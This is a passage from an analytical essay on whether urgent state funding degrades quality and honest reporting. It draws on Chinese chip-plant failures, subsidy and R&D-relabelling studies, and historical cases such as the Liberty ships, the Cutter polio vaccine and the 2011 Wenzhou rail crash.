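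Suppose a unit of speed and a unit of quality are each worth 1, the funder measures speed perfectly, and each extra unit of speed reduces quality by 0.6 units. The best reward per unit of speed is then 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. If urgency raises the value of speed to 1.5, the best reward rises to 0.9. If the builder responds in proportion, the loss of quality more than doubles. The funder deliberately accepts this loss because it wants the plant sooner. Models of races between AI developers use a similar trade-off between speed and safety.

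A funder that measures quality badly can also reward promises by accident. Hongxin's founder could simply write a smaller number of nanometres in his plan, and this justified a far bigger budget.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best evidence comes from building contracts. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, but contracts for remodelling a home rarely do, even though delays can make the owners miserable. They think this is because commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor quality. They also mention another explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would cancel any deadline.

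A fab involves both kinds of work. An inspector can measure whether the floor is level, so a bonus for finishing the building on time is fairly safe. The manufacturing process is much harder for an outsider to judge, so a deadline bonus there could push engineers to declare a production line ready too early. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting such work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong rewards and the rest to another with weaker ones. For a fab, this could mean tying the building contractor's pay to the completion date and paying the process engineers a salary.

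The paper describes the model as best suited to pay periods of a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A fab takes longer to build, and over several years a builder who wants another contract has reason to care about quality even if nobody is measuring it yet. That reason is weaker during a funding surge, when a builder with a poor record can find a new client in another city.

The model implies that quality should fall most where funding depends on meeting deadlines and nobody independent tests the output. Quality should fall much less in a project with the same deadline if outsiders test its yield. The model would be wrong about chips if plants built to tight deadlines without such tests turned out as good as slower ones. An equally large fall in quality at tested plants would also count against the model, and would suggest that haste itself does the damage.

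### Do officials win promotion by delivering growth?

The idea that Chinese officials compete for promotion by producing growth comes mainly from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005). Li and Zhou studied the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that those whose provinces did better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. If promotion works this way, a plant that adds to investment this year helps an official even if it never makes a chip, and a long check only delays the benefit.

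Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the finding. *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, by Pang, Keng and Zhang, lists ten tests, including Li and Zhou's. Three found that growth or revenue significantly helped promotion, five found no significant effect, and two found an effect in counties but not in cities or provinces. Michael Wiebe, who ran one of the ten, also tested city leaders in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) and found no correlation between growth and promotion.

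The evidence that officials are rewarded for growth is strongest at the county level. This matters for chips because urban districts, which rank roughly with counties, backed Hongxin and Dehuai, although Wuhan and its province also supported Hongxin.

Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, examined provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that economic growth did not raise their chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did. They also report that officials are assessed under five headings, one of which is achievement at work, that the final rating depends on the opinions of colleagues, subordinates and superiors, and that no formal rule links the rating to promotion. If they are right, officials might still rush into chips, since backing the central government's favourite industry can show loyalty. This is an inference from their account, but if it holds, the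 plant's output would matter even less to the official.

Even if promotion does not depend on growth, officials might act as if it did. Pang and colleagues tested this by checking whether leaders facing stiffer competition for promotion tried harder. They measured effort by city budgets and borrowing through local financing companies from 2000 to 2015, and found that competition made no significant difference. Because it looks at behaviour, this is stronger evidence against the theory than another study of who was promoted would be. But an official could move money from roads to a chip plant without changing the totals they measured.

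Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Career Incentives, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, found competition in the growth figures themselves. They compared cities' official growth with the growth predicted from satellite images of night-time lights. Leaders exaggerated more when rivals in similar cities were doing well and as their first term went on, most of all in its last year. Exaggeration also seems to have improved their chances of promotion, which is hard to reconcile with Su and Tao's results, although the two studies cover different levels of government.

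This is the most useful of the career studies for questions about honest reporting, because it describes officials misleading the superiors who control money and careers. It also found that officials have reasons not to exaggerate, since a high figure this year raises next year's target and they can blame a predecessor for poor results.

Officials with short terms have less reason to favor a long check. BNN Bloomberg (2022) cites a count in which China's mayors and governors stayed in office for 0.8 years in 2021, down from 2.5 years in 1985. Neither term is long enough to build a fab and raise its yield. But rapid turnover may also weaken competition for promotion, since nobody can learn much about a mayor's performance in ten months.

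The career theory predicts that leaders who are near the end of a first term and have close rivals will announce more chip projects and check them less than leaders who have just arrived. Comparing the dates of project approvals with the dates of officials' appointments could test this. If approvals and failures were spread evenly over officials' terms, career competition would not explain the lax checking, even if it helps explain growth. For now, the career theory is the least certain of these explanations.

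### Why money grows faster than expertise

People learn to judge a chip process mainly by running one, which takes years, so the supply of qualified people can't grow as fast as a budget that triples. Chipmakers also want these people as engineers, and a city inspectorate would struggle to match what Hongxin offered staff from TSMC. Some of the money in a surge therefore raises the salaries of existing experts without adding new ones.

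Suppose a country's inspectors can properly check 100 projects a year, and 100 founders apply. Then applications surge to 300, while the number of inspectors grows by a tenth, so they can check 110. If 30 percent of the projects are bad and the inspectors choose at random, they find 33 of the 90 bad ones and miss 57. Before the surge they missed none, though they were no more competent or honest than they are now. They could choose better than at random, but only if they can spot suspicious applications with little effort.

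If this is a major cause of failure, projects begun at the peak of a surge should fail more often, and get less inspection time, than earlier ones with equally experienced founders. This explanation fits Tsinghua Unigroup's memory plant in Chongqing, which lacked both people and reliable technology. It fits Hongxin and Tacoma less well, because people who knew nothing about chips could have noticed that the projects' private capital was missing.

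### Milestone payments and the power to refuse

Milestone payments, which depend on a checked result, solve the problem only if the funder will refuse to pay when the result is bad. In the example with no premium, the funder pays again even though it knows after the first payment that the project is bad.

The funder's threat to stop paying is credible only if the milestone comes early enough. The bad project costs 2 in total and is worth 1.2 when finished. The funder therefore does better to stop as long as more than 1.2 remains to be spent, which is until it has spent 0.8, or 40 percent of the cost. The urgency premium raises the finished plant's value to the funder to 1.5, so it will refuse only during the first 25 percent of spending. After that, a failed test can still embarrass the builder, but the funder will keep paying.

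A chip plant's trial wafers come too late for a government to rely on them in deciding whether to stop funding. Its milestones have to rest on earlier evidence, such as the partner's capital being in the bank, a signed technology licence or firm orders from customers. The government could also ask founders to prove their process on an existing production line before it pays for a new building, though few chipmakers would want to lend their machines to a future rival.

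A market for abandoned plants also makes it easier for a funder to refuse a second payment. Dehuai's assets sold for about 37 percent of what the company had spent. If the funder in the example could recover 0.37 after the first payment, it would stop, because continuing would gain it only 0.2. With the urgency premium, continuing would gain it 0.5, so it would pay again.

Dewatripont and Maskin consider a cheaper option, in which the bank pays founders to return the first loan before spending it. Founders with bad projects would take the payment, and those with good projects would continue. But the payment would attract people with hopeless projects who want only the money.

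In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the effect of a milestone payment also depends on what is measured. A payment for completing the building rewards little besides speed. A payment for a stated yield is much harder to earn while neglecting quality if an outsider chooses the wafers and confirms the result. Their comparison of home and commercial building contracts indirectly supports this, but neither paper tests milestone payments in a state programme.

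### What urgency can improve

Refusing further funding too easily can also mean missing good projects, as Dewatripont and Maskin show by adding a slow but very profitable project to their model. For example, the slow project might cost 1 in each of two periods and return 2.6, a gain of 0.6, while a quick one costs 1 and returns 1.3, a gain of 0.3. Lenders who can't pay twice will never finish the slow project, so capable founders choose the quick one. Lenders who can pay twice get the better project along with some bad ones, and in the model the gains can outweigh the losses. A new fab is this kind of slow project, so by this reasoning Hefei's willingness to keep paying for CXMT looks like good judgment. But a year before the first working chip, a good slow project and a bad one can have very similar accounts.

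Urgent funding can also pay for several attempts at once. If one attempt has a 30 percent chance of working, three independent attempts have a 66 percent chance that at least one will, which may be worth the money when delay is expensive. Parallel attempts also let the funder compare results. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, they can make a threat to refuse further funding more credible, because a lender that has put all its money into two projects can't rescue both if both turn out badly. This requires a fixed budget. The threat isn't credible if founders expect another round of money, as the Big Fund's three phases might lead them to. The attempts also aren't independent if they all depend on the same small pool of engineers.

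Senior leaders also watch a national priority closely and can demand answers that a minor programme would never have to give. Such a programme can also have the money to pay inspectors well enough to keep them. These advantages are a serious objection to the claim that urgency weakens checking. The premium in the worked example is a choice, and leaders who cared only about working chips would have more reason than anyone to find out early that a plant couldn't make them.

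Researchers can measure whether leaders use their attention this way. If urgency brings scrutiny, inspectors would spend more time on each project during a surge than before it, and bad news would reach the funder sooner. Wuhan Hongxin counts against this, since it stayed at the top of the city's list of key projects after its builders had gone unpaid, but one project is weak evidence about the average.

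## Do subsidies lower the quality of technology or the honesty of reports on average?

Hongxin and the other failed chip plants became well known because they failed, so they are poor evidence of what public money usually does. To find the usual effect, economists have studied the accounts, tax returns and patent records of thousands of Chinese companies. On average, subsidised companies did not become more productive. Companies that reported enough research to earn a tax cut had relabelled a good part of their ordinary expenses as research. Researchers disagree about whether subsidies made inventions worse. Their studies cover industry in general rather than chip plants, and none compares urgent subsidies with ordinary ones.

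### Productivity

Since 2007, Chinese law has required listed companies to disclose the cash subsidies they receive. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, used these disclosures to follow non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen until 2018. Their annual subsidies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion over that period.

They measured productivity by comparing a company's sales with what its workers, assets and materials would normally produce in its industry. A company that sells 10 percent more than another with the same inputs is 10 percent more productive. They then compared each company with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the result, and allowed for anything that affected all companies in a given year.

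Companies tended to receive more subsidies after less productive years, and their productivity then fell slightly further. The estimates imply that a company whose subsidies doubled for three years in a row was about 2 percent less productive at the end. The estimated effects of subsidies that companies described as support for research or new equipment were also slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

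This doesn't prove that the money did harm. Officials may have rescued companies that were already declining for other reasons, and Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. The way the researchers handled missing subsidies could also have a large influence on the result. About 6 percent of the yearly records show no subsidy, and they counted these as zero on a logarithmic scale, which puts zero extremely far from even a small payment.

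The study has two more limits for chips. It counts only cash, so it leaves out cheap loans, free land and shareholdings, including the Big Fund's investments. It also follows each subsidy for only two years after the year of payment. A company building a fab adds billions of yuan in assets long before it sells a chip, so by this measure it would look unproductive for years, even if the plant turned out well.

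Other studies of Chinese subsidies have reached different conclusions, sometimes about the same programme. Branstetter and colleagues describe two studies of Innofund, a government fund for small technology companies. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched funded companies with similar unfunded ones and found that the funded companies had more patents, exports and sales of new products, and later had higher productivity. Wang, Li and Furman used the fund's internal records to compare applicants on either side of the cut-off for a grant, and found that a grant did not improve companies' survival, patenting or access to venture capital.

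The difference in method probably explains much of this. Matching works only if the researchers can see everything the fund's officials saw. If officials chose companies because of a founder's talent that the data don't record, those companies would have done better even without the money. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off is a fairer test, because they are nearly alike except for the grant. But it measures the effect only on borderline applicants, and the grants may have helped the best ones.

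Several studies in other countries have found that well-targeted subsidies raise the productivity of small companies, at least modestly. Small companies often struggle to borrow, so a grant can pay for a good project that would not otherwise happen. The largest recipients in China's chip drive were big manufacturers with state shareholders. This argument is weaker for them, though they too would find few private lenders willing to finance a new fab.

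### Shipyards

Shipbuilding resembles chipmaking more than most industries do, because shipyards and fabs are both large, expensive plants that can take orders from anywhere. China also supported its shipyards in ways that never appeared as cash payments in company accounts.

Kalouptsidi's *Detection and Impact of Industrial Subsidies* (2018), which Branstetter and colleagues summarise, estimated this hidden support from the shipyards' behaviour. A yard accepts an order when the price covers its costs, so if Chinese yards suddenly begin taking many more orders at prices they used to turn down, something must have cut their costs. A model of the world shipping market can then estimate how large the cut was. Any such method might fail to separate subsidies from real improvements in efficiency, which also cut costs, if both came at the same time.

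Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur built on this work in *China's Industrial Policy* (2019). They concluded that the subsidies greatly increased the yards' output and world market share but did little for long-term profits or innovation. Other Chinese industries gained little from the yards' growth, and the programme cost more than it was worth.

The shipyard result is a reason for caution about the chip industry's fast-growing output, because the shipyards' output also grew fast, but it is not a forecast. A government might reasonably accept a loss on chips in order to be able to make them at all, and a calculation based on profits and prices would miss that benefit.

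According to Branstetter and colleagues, Beason and Weinstein (1996) compared Japanese industries and found no relationship between government support and productivity growth. One part of the Japanese bureaucracy promoted rising industries while other officials protected jobs in weak ones. Chinese cities and ministries also have different aims. *Picking Winners?* reports that subsidies were associated with slightly higher employment in the year they were paid, which hints at the same conflict.

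### Patents

Productivity can stay flat while a country's inventions improve, because new technology takes years to raise it. Patents are the usual measure of inventions. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Haste makes waste?* that in the mid-2000s the Chinese government introduced targets and subsidies based on the number of patents, and that China accounted for 46 percent of the world's patent applications in 2020. They also report that the overall quality of China's patents had been declining since 2008.

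China grants three kinds of patent. An invention patent covers a new product or process, and an examiner checks whether it is new. A utility model covers a new shape or structure and gets a much lighter check, and a design patent covers only the look of a product. A company that needs more patents can therefore get them easily by filing designs. Chen and Zhang (2018) matched Chinese companies with their patent applications and found that patent subsidies increased only design patents, while companies' research spending increased all three kinds.

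Part of the problem was that the government counted patents without regard to quality. InnoCom, a programme that gives a lower tax rate to companies certified as high-tech, rewards them for holding patents, and bought patents can count. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies*, found that the programme lowered the value of patents. They suggest that companies either filed worse patents or bought patents that were worth more to the previous owner.

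Lin, Wu and Wu, in *Could government lead the way?*, compared Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that patent subsidies increased the number of patents and improved a set of quality measures built from Google Patents.

Their data end in 2010, so they cover only the start of the decline that Cao, Jiang and colleagues describe. A subsidy can also increase the number of valuable patents while lowering average quality. Suppose inventors in a province file 100 patents, 20 of them valuable, and a subsidy raises the total to 300, 30 of them valuable. The province then has 50 percent more valuable patents, but their share has fallen from 20 percent to 10. A government that wants inventions could be satisfied with this, but a patent examiner with three times as many applications to read, or a fund manager who uses patents to choose companies, would be worse off.

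Patents filed abroad are less likely to be padding, since a company that only wants to meet a Chinese target has little reason to pay for one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Do Innovation Subsidies Make Chinese Firms More Innovative?*, used a survey of Chinese employers and found that subsidised companies received more patents in China and were more likely to introduce new products, but did not necessarily receive more patents abroad. The new products are evidence in favour of the subsidies, although the companies reported them themselves. The subsidies went mainly to state-owned and politically connected companies, and political connections mattered more than state ownership in determining who received them.

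### Subsidies before and after the removal of officials

If connections decide who gets the money, subsidies might work better once corrupt officials are gone. *Anticorruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation* (Fang, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) tests this using the removal of 42 top provincial officials for corruption between 2012 and 2018, and 52 unexpected changes of leadership in the provincial technology bureaus that hand out much of the research money. It covers listed companies in industries that do a lot of research, such as electronics and pharmaceuticals.

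SCCEI's *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China* uses the share of a company's revenue spent on entertainment and travel as a sign of corruption, and the number of invention patents it obtained relative to its research spending as a sign of merit. Before the removals, companies that spent more on entertainment and travel received more subsidies, while merit made little difference after controlling for other company characteristics. After the removals, merit mattered more and entertainment and travel spending mattered less.

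The subsidies also seem to have achieved more after corruption fell. A subsidy larger by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, was then associated with 56 percent more innovation later on, as measured by American patents. These patents are good evidence because American examiners have no Chinese target to meet.

The measures of corruption and merit are rougher. Honest salespeople also travel and take customers to dinner, so spending on these is an imperfect sign of corruption. The measure of merit depends on invention patents and reported research spending, both of which companies have reasons to inflate.

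Replacing an official also changes more than the level of corruption. Hou and Li (2022) studied subsidies after China's 2008 stimulus and found that new provincial governors gave a larger share to state-owned companies immediately after taking office, then shifted toward private businesses as they got to know them. Comparing the years before and after a removal therefore mixes the effect of less corruption with the effect of a new governor's habits. The bureau changes help with this problem because most did not involve a scandal. An earlier draft, *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation* (2019), described those departures as routine, whereas the published article calls them unanticipated. This matters a little, since companies can prepare for a routine retirement.

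The anti-corruption campaign also frightened officials who kept their posts, and they stopped favouring companies that spent heavily on entertainment. But they did not become better at choosing capable companies. If managers at the Big Fund respond in the same way, the investigations there will have reduced bribery without improving their ability to judge chip companies.

### Research that was not research

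The best evidence on honesty comes from InnoCom's tax cut. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. A certified company pays corporate tax at 15 percent instead of 25 if its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. The share is 6 percent for small companies, 4 for medium ones and 3 for large ones.

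The cut applies to a company's whole profit, so the last bit of reported research needed to qualify can save a lot of tax. A company with 1 billion yuan of sales and 100 million yuan of profit owes 15 million yuan in tax if it reports 30 million yuan of research, but 25 million if it reports 29.9 million.

The researchers worked out how much of the reported research was real in several steps:

1. They counted the companies at each level of research spending. Large companies piled up at exactly 3 percent, medium ones at 4 and small ones at 6, and no group piled up at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which already enjoyed low tax rates, showed no such pile until a reform in 2008 took those rates away.
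2. They drew a smooth curve through the companies far from the thresholds to estimate how the rest would have looked without the tax cut. The difference between this curve and the actual pattern is the extra research that companies reported because of the programme.
3. They looked at the companies' other administrative costs, such as office salaries and business travel. Chinese accounting rules put research in the same category, so an accountant can move an expense from one line to the other without inventing a receipt. Just at the threshold, these other costs suddenly dropped.
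4. They checked other ways to cheat. A company could also reach the threshold by understating its sales, but sales did not drop there. Other kinds of expenses did not shift either.
5. They built a model in which each company chooses how much real research to do and how much to fake, knowing that a larger fake is more likely to bring punishment. They adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated companies reproduced the patterns in the tax records.

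| Annual sales | Research needed, as a share of sales | Extra research reported in 2011 by companies near the threshold | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

The drop for large companies equals about a quarter of the research they needed to report. The model gives a similar estimate: on average, 24.2 percent of the research that participating companies reported was relabelled expenses. The share was about 4 percent at companies near the honest end and 42 percent at those near the other. Companies with few good research projects relabelled the most.

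The programme also led a typical participating company to increase its spending on real research by about 16 percent. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real research raises productivity by 9 percent, which is in line with estimates from richer countries.

The 24 percent estimate is uncertain mainly because some of the missing costs may not have been relabelled. A company might really have cut its office budget to pay for engineers, or the tax cut might have led its accountants to record research they had previously overlooked. When Chen and colleagues assumed that such causes explained a quarter of the missing costs, their other estimates barely changed. They also fitted the model to large companies, which do more than 80 percent of the research, so its results are less certain for small ones.

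Relabelling can also mislead a government about whether research raises productivity. Suppose the company with 1 billion yuan of sales used to spend 20 million on research and now reports 30 million, of which 24 percent is relabelled. Its real research has risen by about 14 percent, not 50. A ministry that believed the report would expect productivity to rise by about 4 percent, but the actual rise would be little more than 1 percent. The ministry might conclude that Chinese research is unproductive, when much of the reported increase in research never took place. This could partly explain why *Picking Winners?* found that research subsidies did not raise productivity, although that study covers grants, not tax cuts.

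Cash subsidies give companies their own reasons to mislead. Branstetter and colleagues found that companies added staff in the year they received a subsidy and shed some the year after. The changes were very small, but the researchers suspect that companies hired temporarily to qualify. More strikingly, they learned from interviews with managers and consultants in three cities that companies increasingly hire brokers to find subsidies and prepare the paperwork. The brokers take a share of the money if the application succeeds. The managers may not know which programme is paying them or what they are supposed to do in return. A report written this way can be true in every detail without describing anything the company did differently.

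None of these studies can count outright fabrications, such as a sale that never took place. Chen and colleagues think companies have little room to fabricate transactions in tax returns, because China's tax authorities hold invoices from both the buyer and the seller. Their finding is therefore about false reports of what a payment was for, which an outsider can't check even after confirming that the payment happened. A chip company's claims about its yield are hard to check for a similar reason.

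### Checking a few companies or all of them

InnoCom required a special audit, and companies still relabelled about a quarter of their research, but the audits had some use. Chen and colleagues compared the programme with the tax credit that many Western countries use, which pays every company a percentage of its extra research. They measured the tax lost under each scheme relative to the real research it produced. If nobody relabels, the credit costs about 0.15 on this scale and InnoCom costs 2.5.

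The comparison reverses when companies cheat. The credit is open to all companies, so the tax office must spread its auditors over many more of them, and each cheat is less likely to be caught. With as much relabelling as under InnoCom, the credit would cost 4.13. The two schemes cost the same when companies relabel about 14 percent of the research they report under the credit. A country with strong auditors should therefore prefer the credit, while one with weak auditors can do better with a threshold, which leaves fewer companies to audit.

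This result supports the argument that a flood of applications weakens checking, though it comes from a simulation, not an actual policy change. It also gives some support to China's 2020 decision to concentrate chip projects in fewer places. Concentration would make reporting more honest only if the number of competent inspectors stayed the same while the number of projects fell.

### Urgent money and ordinary money

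The size, speed and urgency of funding usually rise together in a surge, so a study would need to hold two of them steady to measure the effect of the third. The studies of Chinese companies don't do this.

Chen and colleagues used their model to simulate larger and smaller tax cuts. With the threshold at 6 percent of sales, lowering the special tax rate from 21 percent to 10 percent raised the relabelled share of reported research by almost ten percentage points. Companies also did more real research, but the larger tax cut drew in companies that were less productive and had fewer good projects. If this holds for other subsidies, larger ones would make reports less honest even without any urgency.

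The closest thing in the data to a rapid surge in funding is the 2008 stimulus, the Chinese government's response to the global financial crisis. Branstetter and colleagues used language software and a team of assistants to sort about 500,000 subsidy records by purpose. The 2008 increase was most visible in general business support and in payments whose purpose the company had not explained. The researchers conclude that companies received large sums for running their ordinary business or for no particular reason.

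The records don't fully support the second part of that conclusion. A vague note in a company's accounts shows that the company explained little, and companies seem to face no penalty for this, but the officials who sent the money may have had a clear reason. General support is also sensible in a crisis when healthy companies can't sell their goods, because the government then wants to keep companies open, rather than get them to make something new as it does in a chip drive.

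The researchers also did not test whether the money paid in 2008 worked worse than money paid in calmer years. They controlled for everything that affected all companies in the same year, which removed any nationwide effect of the hurry along with the effect of the recession. They could use their data to estimate the effect of the 2008 payments separately, but the result would be hard to interpret because companies that needed help in 2008 were in unusual trouble.

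*Haste makes waste?* does not settle the matter either, despite its title. Cao, Jiang and colleagues model companies that choose between a few radical inventions and many small improvements, under subsidies that reward the number of inventions. A government could make this mistake without being in a hurry, and an urgent program could avoid it by paying only for inventions that outsiders had tested.

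This leaves the effect of urgency itself unmeasured. If urgent subsidies fail for the same reasons as ordinary ones, better rules for counting patents, research and staff would help as much in a surge as at any other time, and the government could keep its pace. If hurry does additional damage, for example by leaving no time to ask a bank whether a partner's capital has arrived, the government would also have to slow some payments. At Hongxin, at least, the district had years to check, so haste alone does not explain that failure.

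## How did other urgent state programmes fare on quality and safety?

None of the company studies measures whether urgent state funding makes products more dangerous, and Hongxin never made a product, so evidence on safety has to come from urgent programmes that delivered something. Five are worth comparing: the American cargo ships of the Second World War, the first polio vaccine, China's high-speed railways, the American Covid-19 vaccines and China's missile forces.

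In the first three, people died because of flaws that nobody caught in time. In the Covid programme, a regulator kept the power to refuse the product, and the worst manufacturing failure wasted money and vaccine. Too little is known about the missiles to put them in either group.

### Ships that cracked

Between 1941 and 1945, American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one simple design, because German submarines were sinking Allied ships faster than anyone could replace them. To save time, the yards welded the steel plates instead of riveting them and assembled large sections on land before joining them on the slipway. Many of the welders were new to the trade. The first ships took about eight months to build, and later ones took about six weeks.

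Some of the hulls cracked, occasionally in calm water. In January 1943 the Schenectady, a welded tanker from the same wartime fleet, split almost in two at a dock in Oregon. Three Liberty ships broke in half. A board convened by the Secretary of the Navy reported in 1946 that the steel became brittle in the cold and that cracks started at sharp hatch corners and flawed welds. In a riveted hull a crack often stops at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is in effect one continuous piece of steel, so a crack can run around it.

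This happened even though no inspection had been abolished. The usual test of ship steel was to pull a sample until it broke, which measures strength but gives little indication of brittleness in cold water. That test had been good enough for riveted ships. Some results were also false. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman heard that workers at a US Steel subsidiary had been faking tests on steel plate.

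Economists know the Liberty ships mainly as a textbook case of learning by doing, because the hours of labour needed for each ship fell steadily as the yards built more of them. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records in the National Archives to add the yards' investment in equipment and the quality of the ships to the usual calculation. Including the equipment changed the estimated rate of learning. He also found that part of the measured gain in productivity came from building ships of lower quality.

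In an invented example, a yard cuts its labour from a million hours per ship to 500,000, and 50,000 of the saved hours come from careless welding. A tenth of the apparent gain then comes from building a worse ship, which wouldn't show up in a count of finished ships. Thompson corrected the yards' gains for this kind of loss in quality. His result fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that rewarding speed can draw effort away from quality, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the yards became fast mainly by building badly.

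Haste wasn't the only cause. Engineers did not yet understand how welded steel fails, and in 1938, in peacetime, a welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium had broken apart in cold weather. A slower programme might have repeated the mistake on fewer ships. During the war, builders rounded the hatch corners and added riveted straps to stop cracks. Keeping the ships in service was defensible, since enemy action sank far more Liberty ships than cracks did.

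### A vaccine released on paperwork

The polio vaccine is a cleaner comparison because the same people checked it in two different ways a year apart. Jonas Salk made his vaccine by treating live poliovirus with formaldehyde until it could no longer infect anyone. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for the 1954 field trial and ordered vaccine in advance to keep the manufacturers in production. The federal government only licensed the vaccine, so this was an urgent public programme but, unlike the Big Fund, not a state-funded one.

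For the trial, the charity agreed to use no vaccine until the manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's laboratory and the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control had all tested it. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturer's, which meant that live virus had survived the formaldehyde. The charity's advisers postponed the trial by four weeks to review the vaccine. They then used vaccine from only the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, to reduce variation. Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, had made lots that passed the tests, but no child in the trial received them. The trial found no excess of paralysis among vaccinated children.

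The researchers announced the polio vaccine trial's success on April 12, 1955. The Public Health Service had planned to move quickly, and within days it licensed six manufacturers and released the first lots. It cleared most lots by reading the manufacturers' production and test records. Before release, its own laboratory completed tissue culture tests for live virus on only about half the lots and monkey tests on six. Manufacturers had also left out a preservative that had weakened the trial vaccine, and Salk's data on the new version covered 6,000 children.

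Reading records was normal for other vaccines, and the officials had some reason to trust it, since everyone believed the formaldehyde process left a wide margin of safety. But manufacturers had to submit records only for the lots they wanted to sell, not for those they had thrown away. The later investigation found that live virus had "not infrequently" turned up after the process should have killed it all.

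A simple calculation shows why the missing lots mattered. If a 100-litre lot contains one live virus particle per litre and a laboratory tests half a litre, the chance that the sample contains no live particle is about 61 percent. A manufacturer that makes ten such lots will on average discard about four and submit about six with no failed tests on record. Each of the six would yield 100,000 one-millilitre doses, about a hundred of them containing live virus. A reviewer who saw only those six would find nothing wrong, because the evidence that the process was failing would be in the records of the four discarded lots.

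On April 25 the Public Health Service heard of a Chicago child who had become paralysed about a week after a Cutter injection. Five more reports came from California the next day, and on April 27 the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine. By late May investigators had these figures:

| Manufacturer | People vaccinated | Polio cases within about a month | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
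| Cutter | 409,000 | 69 | 17 |
| The other four | 4,985,000 | 44 | Under 1 |

It was hard to dispute that live virus in Cutter's vaccine had caused the paralysis. In 43 of the 55 paralysed Cutter patients with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb, as it does in monkeys injected with live virus. Cutter cases also appeared in Idaho when the state had no known polio from other sources.

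Estimates of the full toll vary with what they count. Time reported the government's later figures as 79 cases among the vaccinated children and 90 among their contacts, with the excess coming from six of Cutter's 17 lots. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed more than 250 cases to the company's vaccine. The federal teaching site DocsTeach lists 164 people paralysed, 10 dead and about 200,000 infected by the vaccine. *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005) puts the number of mild illnesses at 70,000. The sources differ much less on paralysis and death than on infections and mild illnesses, which are estimates because most polio infections cause few symptoms.

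The government then required manufacturers to take samples in a uniform way and test for live virus at two critical points in production, and it planned to make the old guidelines binding. Government scientists began working inside the plants during production. The Public Health Service also turned its small biologics laboratory into a separate division with more staff. In its report, the Service compared vaccines to jet engines and said that makers of very precise products should rely mainly on tests during manufacture, because testing the finished product can't replace them, advice that would also suit a chip fab.

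The campaign resumed within weeks, under the new standards. By 1957 American polio cases had fallen to 5,485, about 90 percent below their peak, according to Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*. A long delay would have meant more deaths, which is a serious argument for speed, but it does not justify what officials did in April 1955. The 1954 delay suggests that stopping to check again would have taken roughly four weeks.

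### A ministry that inspected itself

China's Ministry of Railways bought its own signalling equipment, ran the trains and decided whether the equipment was safe. On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of a stalled one on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The government's inquiry counted 172 injured.

A lightning strike had set off the failure. Railway Gazette reports that a fuse blew in a signal control unit called the LKD2-T1, which then showed a false green light for a section of track where a train was standing. Railway signals are supposed to turn red if the equipment breaks. A technician noticed three faulty signals near Wenzhou but missed the fourth, which was the false green. Staff also failed to warn the driver of the second train in time.

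The inquiry published its findings on December 28. Han (2012), in a railway trade journal, gives the most detailed English summary. A design institute at the state signalling company, CRSC, had developed the unit without setting up a formal team and had not fully assessed or tested it, and CRSC had not supervised the institute properly. The ministry had mishandled the bidding and inspections, and it let the unit go into service at Wenzhou before it had been tested enough. LaFraniere (2011) also reported in the New York Times that investigators had found irregularities in the bidding and substandard safety inspections.

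Unlike the fault in the Liberty ships, this one could have been found without new science. An engineer who blew the fuse on a test bench and watched the light would probably have seen it. This case is also closer to the chip plants than the ships are, because a state buyer accepted a state supplier's product without having the claim tested.

The pressure for speed came from the top. Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth?* reports that the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, rode in the cab of a test train in December 2010 and is said to have ordered the driver to hold its maximum speed while a foreign engineer begged them to slow down. The story, if true, shows the minister's attitude, but the crash had nothing to do with how fast a test train could go. National prestige probably made delay awkward too. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) compares the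 standing of the bullet trains to that of China's manned space programme.

It is fair to question the inquiry's findings because the government was investigating its own ministry. The investigators missed their legal deadline of November 20 and gave little explanation, for which even state media criticised them. According to Beijing Review (2011), they held three people mainly responsible: Liu, his former deputy chief engineer Zhang Shuguang, and CRSC's former chairman. Liu and Zhang were already under investigation for corruption before the crash, so they were easy for the government to blame. But the inquiry also published embarrassing details about a national showpiece, which governments rarely invent. Its technical findings are probably more reliable than its ranking of the culprits.

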